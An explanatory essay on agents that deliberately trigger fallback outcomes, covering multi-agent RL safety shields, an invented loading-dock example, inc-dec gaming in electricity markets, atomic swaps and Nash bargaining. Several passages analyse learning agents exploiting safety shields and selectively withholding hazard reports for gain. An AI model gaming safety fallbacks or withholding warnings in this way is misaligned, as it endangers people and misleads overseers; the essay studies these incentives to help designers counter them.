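# Strategic triggering of fallback outcomes by interacting agents

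## What it means to trigger a fallback on purpose

Many multi-agent systems have a rule for when the agents fail to produce an acceptable result. The outcome that the rule imposes is called the fallback. For example, if two warehouse robots head for the same spot, both stop; if an online sale falls through, the platform refunds the buyer; and if two negotiating programs reach no deal, a human manager decides. Designers usually treat the fallback as a safety net, an outcome that nobody wants but that keeps a bad situation from getting worse.

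Sometimes an agent wants the fallback to happen. A refund may be generous, a manager may tend to side with one party, or a stop may hurt a competitor more than it hurts the agent that caused it. Strategic triggering means causing the fallback on purpose because it benefits the agent or harms someone else. People and firms have done this for a long time, and much of the evidence comes from electricity markets, credit markets, contracts and arbitration. These cases are only analogies for AI agents, about which there is less direct evidence.

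### Agents, joint actions and equilibrium

The vocabulary comes from game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. A player, or agent, can be a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Each agent picks an action, and the joint action is the list of all their actions. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent, by that agent's own measure. A program "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that the outcome gives it a higher payoff.

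For agents that learn by trial and error, the measure is usually the reward that the designer programmed. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) uses the standard formal setting, a Markov game. At each step, every agent observes the state of the world and acts, and the state and their joint action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each agent then receives its own reward. Over time, each agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on the state, that maximizes its expected total reward, which also depends on the other agents' policies.

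An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, where no agent can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice. Such choices are stable, but they need not be good for any of the agents.

### The approved set and the fallback

Now add a designer, who picks an approved set *S* of joint actions and a fallback. If the agents' joint action *a* lies in *S*, the system carries it out. If *a* lies outside *S*, the system imposes the fallback instead. Agent *i* therefore receives:

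- uᵢ(a), its payoff from the joint action, if *a* is in *S*;
- dᵢ, its fallback payoff, if *a* is not in *S*.

The agents still choose freely, but the rule has changed the game. Every joint action outside the set now leads to the same place.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives about the smallest useful approved set. Two agents each pick 0 or 1, and safety excludes only the case where both pick 1, so the approved pairs are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). At (0,0), neither agent can cause a fallback alone, because a single switch leads to another approved pair. At (1,0), however, agent 2 can cause one by switching to 1. An agent that can cause a fallback alone holds a unilateral trigger, and whether it holds one can depend on what the other agent is doing as well as on the rule. When a deal needs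 everyone's assent, every agent always holds a unilateral trigger, because anyone can refuse.

When triggering the fallback carries no fee or penalty, an approved joint action can be an equilibrium only if every agent that can trigger the fallback alone gets at least its fallback payoff from that action.

### Shields and fallback ladders

Engineers already build systems of this form. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) defines a shield as something that uses a model of the system to block or overrule unsafe actions an agent is about to take. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields from one learning agent to several. Their central shield checks the agents' joint action at every step. It replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible, and penalizes each agent whose action it changed.

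In the running example, two agents, blue and orange, are on neighbouring squares. Blue chooses to stay and orange to move left, which would cause a collision. The shield changes (stay, left) to (stay, stay) and gives orange a penalty of −1. A second design splits the map among several shields, each of which replaces unsafe actions with a "default safe action", such as staying put. Both designs prevented every collision in the tests. In one task with four agents, unshielded training produced about 14,400 collisions over 20,000 episodes, and shielded training produced none. Raising the penalty for collisions did not work as a substitute for shielding. One of the two learning algorithms tested still had collisions on some maps, and on two maps its agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

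The substitute in this design varies with what the agents asked for, so the single number dᵢ is a simplification. The choice of substitute also favors some agents over others. In the corridor example, the collision rule would equally permit (left, left), which also changes only one agent's action, so minimal interference does not determine which agent gives way. As the example stands, blue loses nothing by refusing to give way, and orange bears the loss. If blue had any reason to delay orange, it could do so by standing still.

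Some robots have several fallbacks in a fixed order. In the framework of Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, a planner proposes 8 or 16 candidate movements, and fixed checks strike out any that would, for example, hit an obstacle or leave too little room to brake. If no candidate survives, the robot works down a ladder until a rung succeeds:

1. make a safe stop;
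2. reverse to the last state that had an admissible movement;
3. plan again with more candidates and a shorter horizon;
4. ask a human to take over by remote control.

The full system had a fallback rate of 8 percent over 600 simulated episodes. Zhong and colleagues report the rate because a robot that is safe only by constantly stopping is useless. Their system has one robot, with no other agents to bargain with, but the ladder of fallbacks also applies to groups. An agent can gain more from some fallbacks than from others. For example, it might gain nothing from a safe stop but a good deal from a human takeover.

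All of these designs guard against unsafe actions, but they mostly do not address whether an agent might want the fallback. The 2021 shielding paper does not consider agents that would like the shield to intervene. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) do not assume fully rational agents, because learned agents "do not always act optimally", but the danger they have in mind is error. Adalat and colleagues state that their agents are cooperative and measure them by a common team objective, the sum of all the agents' rewards. Under that assumption, no agent has a private interest in the fallback. This is reasonable for a fleet of rescue drones with one owner, but not for programs that represent competing firms.

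Work on competitive robots does address opposed interests. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a touchdown game in which a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision immediately loses to its opponent. Each robot therefore benefits from a safety violation if its rival is blamed for it. After a collision, the robot that was closing faster on its opponent is at fault, so a robot that stands still while its rival runs into it wins. Wu and colleagues prove that, with perfect safety filters, neither robot can gain by deviating, but the proof covers only play in which both robots keep to safe manoeuvres, which excludes a rival willing to risk a crash.

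### A worked example

The example below and its numbers are invented. Two haulage firms share a loading dock, and each has a scheduling program. Under plan A, firm 1's lorries go first, and under plan B, firm 2's do. Each program names A, names B or refuses. If both name the same plan, that plan takes effect. Otherwise, the loading slot closes and each firm receives whatever compensation its contract provides. Three versions of that compensation give three possible fallbacks.

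| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Agent 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 | 4 | 10 | +2 |
| Plan B | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Fallback (3,0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Fallback (5,2) | 5 | 2 | 7 | +3 |
| Fallback (7,2) | 7 | 2 | 9 | +5 |

With fallback (3,0), both programs do better under either plan than if the slot closes. Both plans are equilibria. If agent 2 names A, agent 1 gets 6 by naming A and 3 by doing anything else, and the same reasoning holds for agent 2 and for plan B. The slot can still close if each program names its own preferred plan, but then either one would have done better by naming the other's.

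If the fallback rises to (5,2), plan B is no longer an equilibrium, because agent 1 would rather refuse and take 5 than accept 4. Naming A is then at least as good for agent 1 as any alternative, whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 can work this out, it also names A, because it gets 4 that way and only 2 from the fallback. The slot therefore stays open, but the payoff from closing it determines whose lorries go first.

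If the closed slot pays (7,2), agent 1 refuses, because 7 is more than it would get from either plan. Agent 2's payoff drops to 2 and the sum falls from 10 to 9, so triggering the fallback destroys some value as well as moving some from agent 2 to agent 1.

The "Sum" column shows how much shielding research depends on the assumption that agents cooperate. Agents that pursued the total would choose A or B in all three versions, because 10 is more than 3, 7 or 9. The problem arises only when each program pursues its own firm's payoff.

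### Three motives

In the (7,2) version, the agent causes the fallback out of *preference*, because the fallback gives the agent more than anything the other side would agree to.

In the (5,2) version, agent 1 uses *leverage*. It prefers plan A to a closed slot, and it gets plan A because it is willing to close the slot. A threat counts as strategic triggering only if the agent carries it out. Since leverage succeeds when the fallback does not happen, a count of fallbacks will understate how often agents use it.

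*Harm to a rival* can make even a fallback that looks safe attractive. Suppose firm 1 is competing with firm 2 for customers and has built its program to maximise its lead, meaning its own payoff minus firm 2's. That lead is +2 under plan A, −2 under plan B and +3 under the (3,0) fallback, so the fallback is now agent 1's best outcome, even though neither program wanted it for its own sake. Treating this motive as a preference, by rewriting agent 1's payoffs to include agent 2's losses, would be mathematically equivalent. A separate name is still useful because a designer who looks only at what the contract pays each firm would see that agent 1 gets 3 from the fallback and 4 or 6 from the plans, and would conclude that it has no reason to trigger the fallback.

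### Accidents, failed coordination and honest triggers

Many fallbacks have none of these motives behind them. An honest trigger is a fallback caused by a real hazard, a fault or failed coordination, without any agent wanting it. For example, the dock closes because a person walks onto the loading ramp, or the programs name different plans because a message got lost. The same is true when a learning agent tries a move it has never made and the shield overrules it.

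Failed coordination is the easiest of these to confuse with strategy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures to cooperate into miscoordination, where the agents have the same goal, and conflict, where their goals differ. It lists coercion and extortion under conflict. This useful division does not match the one between honest and strategic triggers. Two programs that each hold out for their own favourite under (3,0) are in conflict, because their goals differ, and they end up in the fallback. But neither acted in order to reach it, and both would have avoided it had they read the other correctly.

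"On purpose" needs a meaning that works for programs as well as people. A reasonably good test is whether the agent would have acted differently if, with everything else fixed, its fallback payoff had been lower than its payoff from every approved outcome. The fallback payoff here includes anything the agent gains from a rival's loss. If its behaviour would have changed, the trigger was strategic, because it depended on the fallback payoff. Otherwise, the trigger was honest. The agent doesn't have to reason about fallbacks in words, so a program that drifted into refusing deals because training rewarded refusals also counts as strategic. Whether an outsider can run the test on a real system is a separate and harder problem.

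### Two hard cases

An agent can trigger the fallback without breaking any rule by sending no more proposals until the deadline passes. In the model this is still a choice, because silence leads to the fallback as surely as refusal does. Suppose the fallback is (5,2) and each further round of talks lowers agent 1's payoff by one. If agent 1 needs two more rounds to win plan A, it gets 6 − 2 = 4 by talking and 5 by staying silent, so it goes silent. If the fallback were (3,0), it would keep talking. By the test, its silence is therefore a mild form of strategic triggering. An agent whose connection dropped would have gone silent at any fallback payoff, so its trigger is honest. The term "strategic triggering" describes a cause and doesn't imply misconduct, so it applies to agent 1 as well as to a saboteur. A buyer who walks away from a car dealer because a better offer is available elsewhere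 does much the same as agent 1.

In the other case, an agent reports a real hazard and also gains from the fallback. Agent 1's sensors detect ice on the ramp, it reports the ice, the slot closes and firm 1 collects 7. The report is true and closing the dock is right. The trigger is honest if the agent would still have reported the ice had the closed slot paid 3. Otherwise, the report depended on the payoff as well as the ice, and the definition makes it strategic because a wish for the fallback was part of its cause.

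A true report can still be strategic, but punishing it would be a mistake, because it gave the system a warning it needed. The harm comes from the reports the agent withholds. If it reports ice when the closed slot gives it 7 but stays quiet when the slot gives it 3, its silence leaves lorries on an icy ramp. A designer who checks only the reports it made will find them all accurate.

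## When the fallback pays better than agreement

In the dock example with fallback (7,2), firm 1's program refuses both plans because a closed slot pays it 7, while the plans pay 6 and 4. A fee for refusing could change its choice. Let cᵢ be agent *i*'s trigger cost, meaning whatever the agent loses by causing the fallback, such as a fee, a deposit or a penalty. An agent with a unilateral trigger causes the fallback when

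dᵢ − cᵢ > vᵢ,

where dᵢ is its fallback payoff and vᵢ is the payoff it expects if play stays inside the approved set.

The trigger cost also loosens the equilibrium condition. An approved joint action *a* can now be an equilibrium only if uᵢ(a) ≥ dᵢ − cᵢ for every agent i that can cause the fallback by deviating alone from *a*.

Both programs at the dock can refuse, so the condition applies to both. Agent 2 always meets it because it gets 2 from the closed slot and at least 4 from either plan. Agent 1's choice depends on the fee.

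| Fee for refusing | Agent 1's fallback payoff after the fee | Plan A (pays agent 1 6) | Plan B (pays agent 1 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | refuses | refuses |
| 2 | 5 | accepts | refuses |
| 4 | 3 | accepts | accepts |

A fee above 1 protects plan A, and a fee above 3 protects both plans. A fee between 1 and 3 keeps the slot open but leaves agent 1's advantage in place. With a fee of 2, agent 1 nets 5 from refusing, as in the (5,2) version, so it still turns down plan B and gets plan A.

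The term vᵢ is an expectation because an agent often has to decide before it knows which approved outcome it would get. If agent 1 thinks plans A and B are equally likely, it expects 5 from staying in, and only a fee above 2 will keep it from refusing. With a fee of 1.5, agent 1 nets 5.5 by refusing, so it refuses even if the programs were about to settle on plan A, which would have given it 6. An agent that is pessimistic about the talks can therefore cause a fallback it would have avoided had it known the outcome.

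A payment between the firms could also keep the slot open, because either plan gives them more in total than the closed slot. With no fee, both firms would gain if they ran plan A and firm 2 paid firm 1 between 1 and 2. The approved set contains no such payment, so the slot closes. If the two fallback payoffs, after fees, totaled more than 10, no payment between the firms could make both prefer either plan to the fallback.

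Economists study this kind of problem in implementation theory, which covers how to write rules that lead self-interested agents to the outcome the designer wants. *Voluntary Implementation* (Jackson and Palfrey, 2001) drops the common assumption that agents must accept whatever the rules produce. In the first of its two models, agents can reject an outcome, and each rejected outcome turns into another that is individually rational, meaning that everyone does at least as well as by refusing. The value of refusing can vary with the circumstances.

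Their main result for this model concerns a rule that picks, roughly, the trades people would make at market-clearing prices. Such trades leave everyone at least as well off as not trading, so the rule satisfies the condition above. But Jackson and Palfrey prove that no mechanism of the kind they study can implement the rule when agents can refuse. Giving each agent at least its fallback payoff is therefore necessary but not always enough to implement a rule.

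Many rules rely on bad outcomes to keep agents honest, and the dock example suggests how the power to refuse can undermine them. Suppose the designer wants firm 1 to end up with a payoff of 1 whenever it falsely claims that its cargo is urgent. If the closed slot gives it a payoff of 7, firm 1 will refuse the punishment and take the 7. The fallback payoff is therefore the minimum for punishments as well as rewards.

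In Jackson and Palfrey's second model, a veto sends the agents back to play the same mechanism again. The value of refusing therefore depends on what an agent expects from the next round and how much it minds the delay.

### Selling power that the network cannot carry

Electricity markets are a well-documented case of companies seeking a fallback because it pays. These companies have human traders and managers, but a program that maximised a plant's profit would have the same incentive.

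In most of Europe, producers sell the bulk of their power a day before delivery. The market is divided into zones, most of them as large as a country, and each zone has a single price for each delivery period. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, explains that this price does not reflect bottlenecks inside the zone. The resulting production plan can therefore send more power down a line than it can carry. When that happens, the system operator, which runs the grid, has plants behind the bottleneck produce less and plants beyond it produce more. This correction is called redispatch. Here, the approved set is the production plans that the grid can carry, and redispatch is the fallback.

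In some countries, including Britain, Italy and Sweden, plants bid for these corrections in a market. A plant that has sold power it will not produce buys back its obligation from the operator at a price that reflects local conditions. That price is low behind a bottleneck, because there is more power than the line can carry away. Increase-decrease (inc-dec) gaming exploits the gap between this low price and the price at which the plant sold the power. The following example uses invented prices per megawatt-hour (MWh).

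1. A plant in the north of a zone costs 65 to run, and the day-ahead price is 60. If it sold power and produced it, it would lose 5, so it would normally sell nothing and earn nothing.
2. The plant's owner expects an overload on the line to the south. It offers power below cost and sells at 60.
3. The operator finds that the line cannot carry the plan and needs northern plants to produce less. The local price is 40.
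4. The plant buys back its obligation at 40, stays switched off and keeps 20.

In terms of the condition, the plant's fallback payoff is 20, and its trigger cost and its payoff inside the approved set are both zero. If the overload never comes, the plant has to run at a loss of 5, so selling is worthwhile whenever the chance of redispatch is above one in five.

A slightly larger example shows who pays. All the customers are in the south. They need 1,000 MWh in a given hour, and the line from the north can carry 600. The operator buys extra power in the south at 70 and sells back the surplus in the north at 40, so it loses 30 on each MWh it moves. In the second column of the table, northern plants with a cost of 65 have sold 100 MWh that they do not intend to produce, and southern plants have kept 100 MWh out of the day-ahead market.

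| | Honest offers | With gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Northern plants sell day-ahead | 800 MWh | 900 MWh |
| Southern plants sell day-ahead | 200 MWh | 100 MWh |
| Operator must move | 200 MWh | 300 MWh |
| Operator's cost | 6,000 | 9,000 |

The same plants run in both cases, with 600 MWh from the north and 400 from the south, but gaming raises the bill by 3,000. The northern plants receive 2,000 of this for staying switched off, and the southern plants receive 1,000 by selling at 70 what they would otherwise have sold at 60. Holmberg calls the southern version "off-and-then-on-again" supply gaming. The incentive extends beyond 100 MWh because, as long as the prices differ, every northern plant gains by selling more on paper and every southern plant by selling less.

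In the example, the honest plan already exceeded the line's capacity by 200 MWh, so no single plant caused the redispatch. Each gaming plant made it larger and collected a share of the money. A penalty for "the agent that caused the fallback" would therefore have no obvious target. Honest plants can also collect the same money. A northern plant with a cost of 50 sells at 60 because producing would earn it 10, and if the operator then sells its obligation back at 40, it keeps 20, as the plant with a cost of 65 does. The two plants' accounts look the same, even though only the plant with a cost of 65 sold because of the fallback.

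### Whether competition cures it

Hirth and Schlecht (2020), in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, built a simple graphical model with one price for the whole zone, followed by a redispatch market with local prices. In equilibrium, firms anticipate the redispatch market when they bid in the zonal one. This worsens congestion, gives producers windfall profits and creates perverse incentives for investors. In the example above, a new plant with a cost of 65 would earn 20 per MWh for standing idle in the north, where the grid has no use for it.

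Hirth and Schlecht show that such gaming can happen under perfect competition, although some participants in the debate had claimed that it requires market power, the ability of a large firm to move prices. A tiny plant that cannot influence either price still profits from the difference between 60 and 40. Market power increases the gain, because a dominant producer behind the bottleneck can push the buy-back price below 40.

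The sceptics have a point about how much each source adds to costs in real markets. In 2011 the British energy regulator, Ofgem, estimated the cost of strategic bidding at the bottleneck between Scotland and England. According to Holmberg, Ofgem put the increase in redispatch costs at £106–115 million from gaming related to market power and a much smaller, though still substantial, £19–36 million from inc-dec gaming.

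In *Congestion management games in electricity markets* (2025), a discussion paper from the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues modelled a limited number of firms that do not know each other's costs. They found that inc-dec gaming remains rational even with strong competition and uncertainty about the network's limits, although a plant that misjudges those limits can lose money. They also tried seven variations in market conditions and design. None eliminated the gaming entirely, though some may have reduced it. The refereed version appeared in *The Energy Journal* in 2026.

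To measure the damage, Ehrhart and colleagues compared market-based redispatch with three benchmarks, which they list in a 2022 version of the paper: expanding the grid, redispatch that pays only costs, and a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves-type auction, in which bidders have no reason to misstate their costs. Market-based redispatch was less efficient than the benchmarks and involved inflated payments.

California tried combining zonal prices with market-based redispatch. According to the Hertie School, the university where Hirth teaches, the state opened a market with two zones after liberalising in 1996–98 and managed congestion inside them by buying changes in output from power plants. Companies including Enron gamed the system. Regulators concluded as early as 1999 that the approach was flawed, but the gaming later contributed to the energy crisis of 2000–01, when California had blackouts. In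 2009 the state adopted nodal pricing, under which each location has its own day-ahead price that already reflects the limits of the lines.

The California crisis had other causes as well, so it cannot show how much damage inc-dec gaming does by itself. The response is better evidence of the harm. Holmberg notes that all the deregulated American electricity markets have since moved to nodal pricing, in large part to curb this gaming. The reform works by changing the first market. Once the northern day-ahead price is also 40, a plant with a cost of 65 has no higher price at which to sell.

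Splitting countries into price regions has proved politically difficult in Europe, and inc-dec gaming has continued there. In *The Role of Demand Flexibility in Addressing Inc-Dec Gaming in Electricity Markets*, Pozzi, Papadaskalopoulos and colleagues (2025) cite empirical evidence of it from Britain, Germany and Italy. Econometric work has examined redispatch costs in Italy.

### Paying only costs

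A designer who cannot change the first market can change what the fallback pays. Germany and Austria use cost-based redispatch, which aims to leave a plant no better off when its output is corrected. According to *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism* (Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, 2025), a plant that has to produce less receives the profit it would have made by running, and a plant that has to produce more receives its operating costs.

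Under this arrangement, when the plant with a cost of 65 sells at 60 and the operator tells it to stay off, it keeps the 60 and hands over the 65 it saved by not running. It loses 5, as it would have by running, so it does better not to sell in the first place. A southern plant with a cost of 55 earns 5 by selling day-ahead and nothing by holding back until the operator calls on it. Both plants now prefer to bid honestly, and no fine or investigation is needed, because the fallback pays what the plant's own plan would have paid.

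According to Holmberg, Hirth and others estimated in 2019 that inc-dec gaming would increase Germany's redispatch volume by 300 to 700 percent if the country replaced cost-based payment with a market-based system. Nobody has tested this projection. Cost-based payment also doesn't remove the bottlenecks that make redispatch necessary. In 2023, Germany, Spain and Poland each redispatched power equal to about 5 percent of their electricity demand, according to Pozzi and colleagues. Since Germany redispatches this much while paying only costs, a high rate of fallbacks is weak evidence of gaming.

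The main objection to cost-based redispatch is that the operator has to know the costs. For a gas plant, it can estimate them from the plant's efficiency and the prices of fuel and emission certificates. For a battery or a factory that could shift its production, Ehrhart and colleagues consider an adequate estimate impossible, because the value of power to its user is private and can change greatly over time. The method therefore nearly excludes flexible consumers and storage, which matters more each year as old thermal plants close and flexible demand grows. European Union rules favour market-based redispatch as the standard method, and proponents such as Cramton (2022), in *Local Flexibility Market*, value it as transparent and open to every technology. Cramton also argues that his own market design mitigates the gaming.

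Errors in the estimate can also restore the gain. If the operator believes that the plant that costs 65 to run costs only 50, it asks for 50 back, and the plant keeps 10 without running. Any underestimate of more than 5 makes the false sale profitable.

The operator must also know how much the plant would really have produced. Since 2012, a British rule has penalised bids that bring "excessive benefits" from a bottleneck, and the Hertie School describes it as basically equivalent to cost-based redispatch. Yet Bloomberg reported in 2024, as Holmberg recounts, that some wind farms were overstating their expected output and then being paid not to produce it. Bloomberg put the cost to consumers at about £100 million a year. The rule does not prevent this because it applies to the price of a bid, not the quantity. If a farm expects wind for 80 MWh, sells 100 and then has to shut down, even a payment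 limited to lost profit covers 20 MWh that the farm would not have produced.

One proposed solution to the cost problem is to pay consumers for being available, but nothing more when the operator calls on them. This was meant to stop consumers from worsening congestion in order to be called. Ehrhart and colleagues analysed this design and found that it also fails.

An example with two factories in the north, where extra consumption relieves the line, shows their reasoning, again with invented numbers. Power costs 60. The first factory values it at 50 and normally would not buy, so the operator would like to be able to switch it on. The second values power at 80 and buys it anyway. A factory must be off before the operator can switch it on. If the operator is certain to call on whoever signs up, the first factory asks for at least 10, because it would lose 10 by running. The second loses nothing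 by waiting, since it still gets its power at 60, so it can bid zero and win the auction. But by dropping out of the day-ahead market, the second factory adds as much to the northern surplus as it removes when it is later switched on.

The operator has paid to correct a problem that the payment created. The result is worse when the operator's call is uncertain, because the second factory sometimes stays off for nothing. Ehrhart and colleagues conclude that such a scheme can work only if it distinguishes between the two kinds of consumer, and the three alternative versions they examined did not solve the problem. Other remedies change the surrounding terms, such as the network tariffs and advance purchases by the operator that Holmberg considers. Grid connection contracts could serve a similar purpose.

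### The free option in an atomic swap

The operator of a northern plant knows before selling that the fallback is likely to pay. In other systems, the fallback becomes attractive only after the agents have agreed, while they are carrying out the agreement. Trades between two blockchains, the shared ledgers that record ownership of cryptocurrencies, work this way.

Suppose Alice holds tokens on one blockchain and Bob holds a token on another. They want to trade without trusting each other or a middleman. In an atomic swap, either both transfers happen or neither does. The usual version relies on a hash, a fingerprint of a secret that anyone can check against the secret but that does not reveal it. In the running example from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya, 2020), Bob's token is worth 2 of Alice's at the start. If they agree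 to swap at that rate, they follow these steps.

1. Alice invents a secret and locks 2 of her tokens under its hash. Bob can collect them if he supplies the secret before a deadline. After the deadline, they return to Alice.
2. Bob locks his token under the same hash, with an earlier deadline.
3. Alice collects Bob's token, and in doing so she reveals the secret.
4. Bob uses the secret to collect Alice's tokens.

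The fallback is a refund, which Bob can trigger by doing nothing at step 2 and Alice by doing nothing at step 3. The refund protects both of them from theft, as intended.

It also gives Alice a valuable choice. If the price of Bob's token rises to 3 before step 3, she completes the swap and gets a token worth 3 for tokens worth 2. If the price falls to 1, she lets the deadline pass and keeps her 2. In each case, Bob would have done better had she made the other choice. In finance, the right to buy at a fixed price until a deadline is a call option, and its buyer normally pays a premium for it. *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps* (Mazumdar, 2022) likens the swap to an American call option, which can be exercised at any time before it expires, except that nobody has paid the premium. Earlier analyses had concentrated on the option held by the party who starts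 the swap, but Xu and colleagues point out that Bob can walk away too.

They solve the game by backward induction, working out the last decision first and using the answer to work out the one before it. Each party maximises the expected value of what it ends up holding, with a discount for waiting. A completed swap also brings a success premium, because a party may have a use for the other's token or may care about its reputation. Their standard value for this premium is 30 percent. Their full model includes the discount and any trend in the price, but the account below leaves out both.

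In step 4, once the secret is out, Bob always collects. If he did nothing, he would lose his own token and get nothing for it.

*Step 3.* Let P be the current price of Bob's token. Alice gets 2 if she takes the refund and 1.3 × P if she completes the swap. She walks away if 2 > 1.3P, that is, when P is below about 1.54. This is the triggering condition again, with a fallback payoff of 2 and no trigger cost. Because of the success premium, she tolerates some fall in the price before she leaves.

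In step 2, Bob has to guess what Alice will do after he locks his token. Suppose the price then rises or falls by 20 percent, with equal chances. If the price is 2.7 when he decides, Alice will complete the swap in either case, but the swap is worth only 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 to Bob, so he keeps his token. If the price is 1.2, Bob would want to swap, but even a rise takes it only to 1.44, and Alice will not complete the swap. Locking his token would gain him nothing and tie it up for hours, so he doesn't. He locks it only at prices between about 1.28 and 2.6.

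At step 1, Alice locks her tokens only if the agreed rate makes the whole sequence worth starting. She pays too much if the rate is too high, and Bob will probably back out at step 2 if it is too low. Using their standard values, Xu and colleagues find that she starts only if the rate is between 1.5 and 2.5.

At a low price, Bob refuses to lock his token because he expects Alice to leave for the refund, which tempts her but not him. An observer who saw only that Bob had failed to lock his token would blame him instead of Alice.

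In Xu and colleagues' model, a trader's decision to complete a swap depends on the price, and traders are not classed as honest or malicious. Alice, with the same aims in both cases, completes the swap when the price is 1.6 and abandons it when the price is 1.5. Xu and colleagues have each party decide immediately, whereas Mazumdar lets each party wait and watch the price while the other's tokens are locked.

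### What a deposit changes

Xu and colleagues define the success rate as the probability that a swap is completed once Alice has locked her tokens. In their simulations, the success rate peaks at an exchange rate inside the workable range and falls on either side. A larger success premium and an upward trend in the price of Bob's token both raise it. Higher volatility lowers the maximum success rate because larger price swings are more likely to make one party walk away.

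The analysis then adds collateral, an amount Q that each party deposits before the swap and forfeits to the other if it stops. This deposit is a trigger cost, and at step 3 Alice now walks away only if 2 − Q > 1.3P. Larger deposits raise the success rate.

A rough calculation for Alice's decision alone uses the paper's standard volatility of 10 percent an hour and its four-hour confirmation time on Bob's chain, and assumes the price is 2 when Bob locks his token.

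| Deposit | Alice walks away below | Chance that she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | about 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | about 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | under 1% |

These percentages come from the simplified condition above, not from Xu and colleagues' simulations, which model the whole sequence. They suggest that a deposit of a tenth of the deal's value could prevent more than half of Alice's withdrawals. Although the deposit is far smaller than the 2 she gets back, it only has to cover the gap between the refund and the swap, and that gap is usually small.

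Bob's behaviour changes as well. He tolerates a higher price before he backs out, because he now loses his deposit if he keeps his token. At a price near zero, he used to refuse to lock his token because he expected Alice to leave. Now he locks the nearly worthless token to get his deposit back, and he also receives Alice's if she then leaves.

Deposits have drawbacks that the success rate does not measure. Xu and colleagues object to an earlier proposal for collateral at least equal to the assets in the trade, because a trader who wanted to swap an entire holding would have to do it in several rounds, each of about half of what remained. Deposits also require someone to observe both chains and decide who stopped. Xu and colleagues knew of no automatic service that could do this, and they call their own set-up theoretical. A deposit penalises a trader whose connection failed as heavily as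 one who left because of the price, since the chains record only that nothing happened before the deadline.

Bisq, a platform for trades between individuals, resembles this arrangement, except that a human arbitrator replaces the automatic service. Members of its community told Xu and colleagues that 3 to 5 percent of trades fail and go to arbitration, and that the share rises when prices are volatile. The rise fits the model, but the figure is informal and includes honest failures as well as strategic withdrawals, so it does not measure how often traders withdraw strategically.

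Mazumdar proposes Quick Swap, a protocol in which a party that leaves the other's coins stranded pays a premium, and a party that no longer likes the deal can cancel it. The right to cancel makes the fallback less harmful, because the other side gets its coins back without waiting for the deadline, but it does not make the refund less tempting.

Xu and colleagues also tried a second variation, which changes the payoff from agreement instead of the payoff from the fallback. Alice and Bob do not fix the rate in advance. Alice chooses how many tokens to lock, and Bob looks at the current price before deciding how much to lock in return. If his token has become more valuable, he can offer less than a whole one, whereas under a fixed rate he would have kept it and let the deal fail. Deals succeed more often than with a fixed rate, and neither party has to post a deposit.

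## Threatening to trigger the fallback

A fallback can determine the agents' payoffs even if neither agent triggers it. Suppose agent 2 names its plan first in the dock example, and the fallback is (5,2). Agent 2 names A because agent 1 would close the slot rather than accept B. The slot opens on time and the log contains no refusal, but the prospect of closure has left agent 1 better off by 2 than under plan B.

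Agent 1's threat to refuse is credible because agent 1 would be better off carrying it out if agent 2 ignored it. With fallback (3,0), the same threat is empty. Agent 1 can announce that it will refuse plan B, but if agent 2 names B anyway, agent 1 gets 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing. Game theorists rule out outcomes that rest on empty threats by requiring each agent's strategy to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Strategies that meet this requirement form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

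The dock has only two plans, but many negotiations are about something divisible, such as a price, where the fallback can shift the terms by small amounts. Two theories give different predictions of how large the shift will be.

### Nash's bargaining solution

Suppose the two firms can split the 10 in any way they like by paying each other. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers with fallback payoffs d₁ and d₂ will settle on the feasible agreement that maximizes

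(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

the product of what each gains over the fallback. He derived this formula from four conditions. The agreement leaves no further gain that both could share, bargainers in identical positions get the same, the units of measurement make no difference, and neither does removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen.

When there is a fixed 10 to divide, each firm gets its fallback payoff plus half of whatever remains. For firm 1, this comes to

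u₁ = 5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

With fallback (3,0), firm 1 gets 6.5 and firm 2 gets 3.5. The split is the same with (5,2), but with (7,2) it is 7.5 to 2.5. Only the difference between the fallback payoffs matters here, so lowering firm 2's fallback payoff by 1 helps firm 1 as much as raising its own by 1. An investment that firm 2 cannot recover may have a similar effect if it leaves firm 2 worse off without a deal.

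Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also modelled the bargaining itself. In his demand game, both parties name a payoff at the same time. If the demands are jointly feasible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get the fallback. This is a system with an approved set and a fallback. By itself, the game predicts little, because any division of the full 10 that gives both firms at least their fallback payoffs is an equilibrium.

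Nash narrowed the range by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. A party that asks for more then risks losing everything it would get above its fallback. At an even split with fallback (3,0), firm 1 has 2 at stake and firm 2 has 5, so firm 1 has less to lose by asking for more. At 6.5 to 3.5, each has 3.5 at stake and neither gains by asking for more. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the field, gives the proof that the equilibria with a chance of agreement approach Nash's solution as the uncertainty shrinks.

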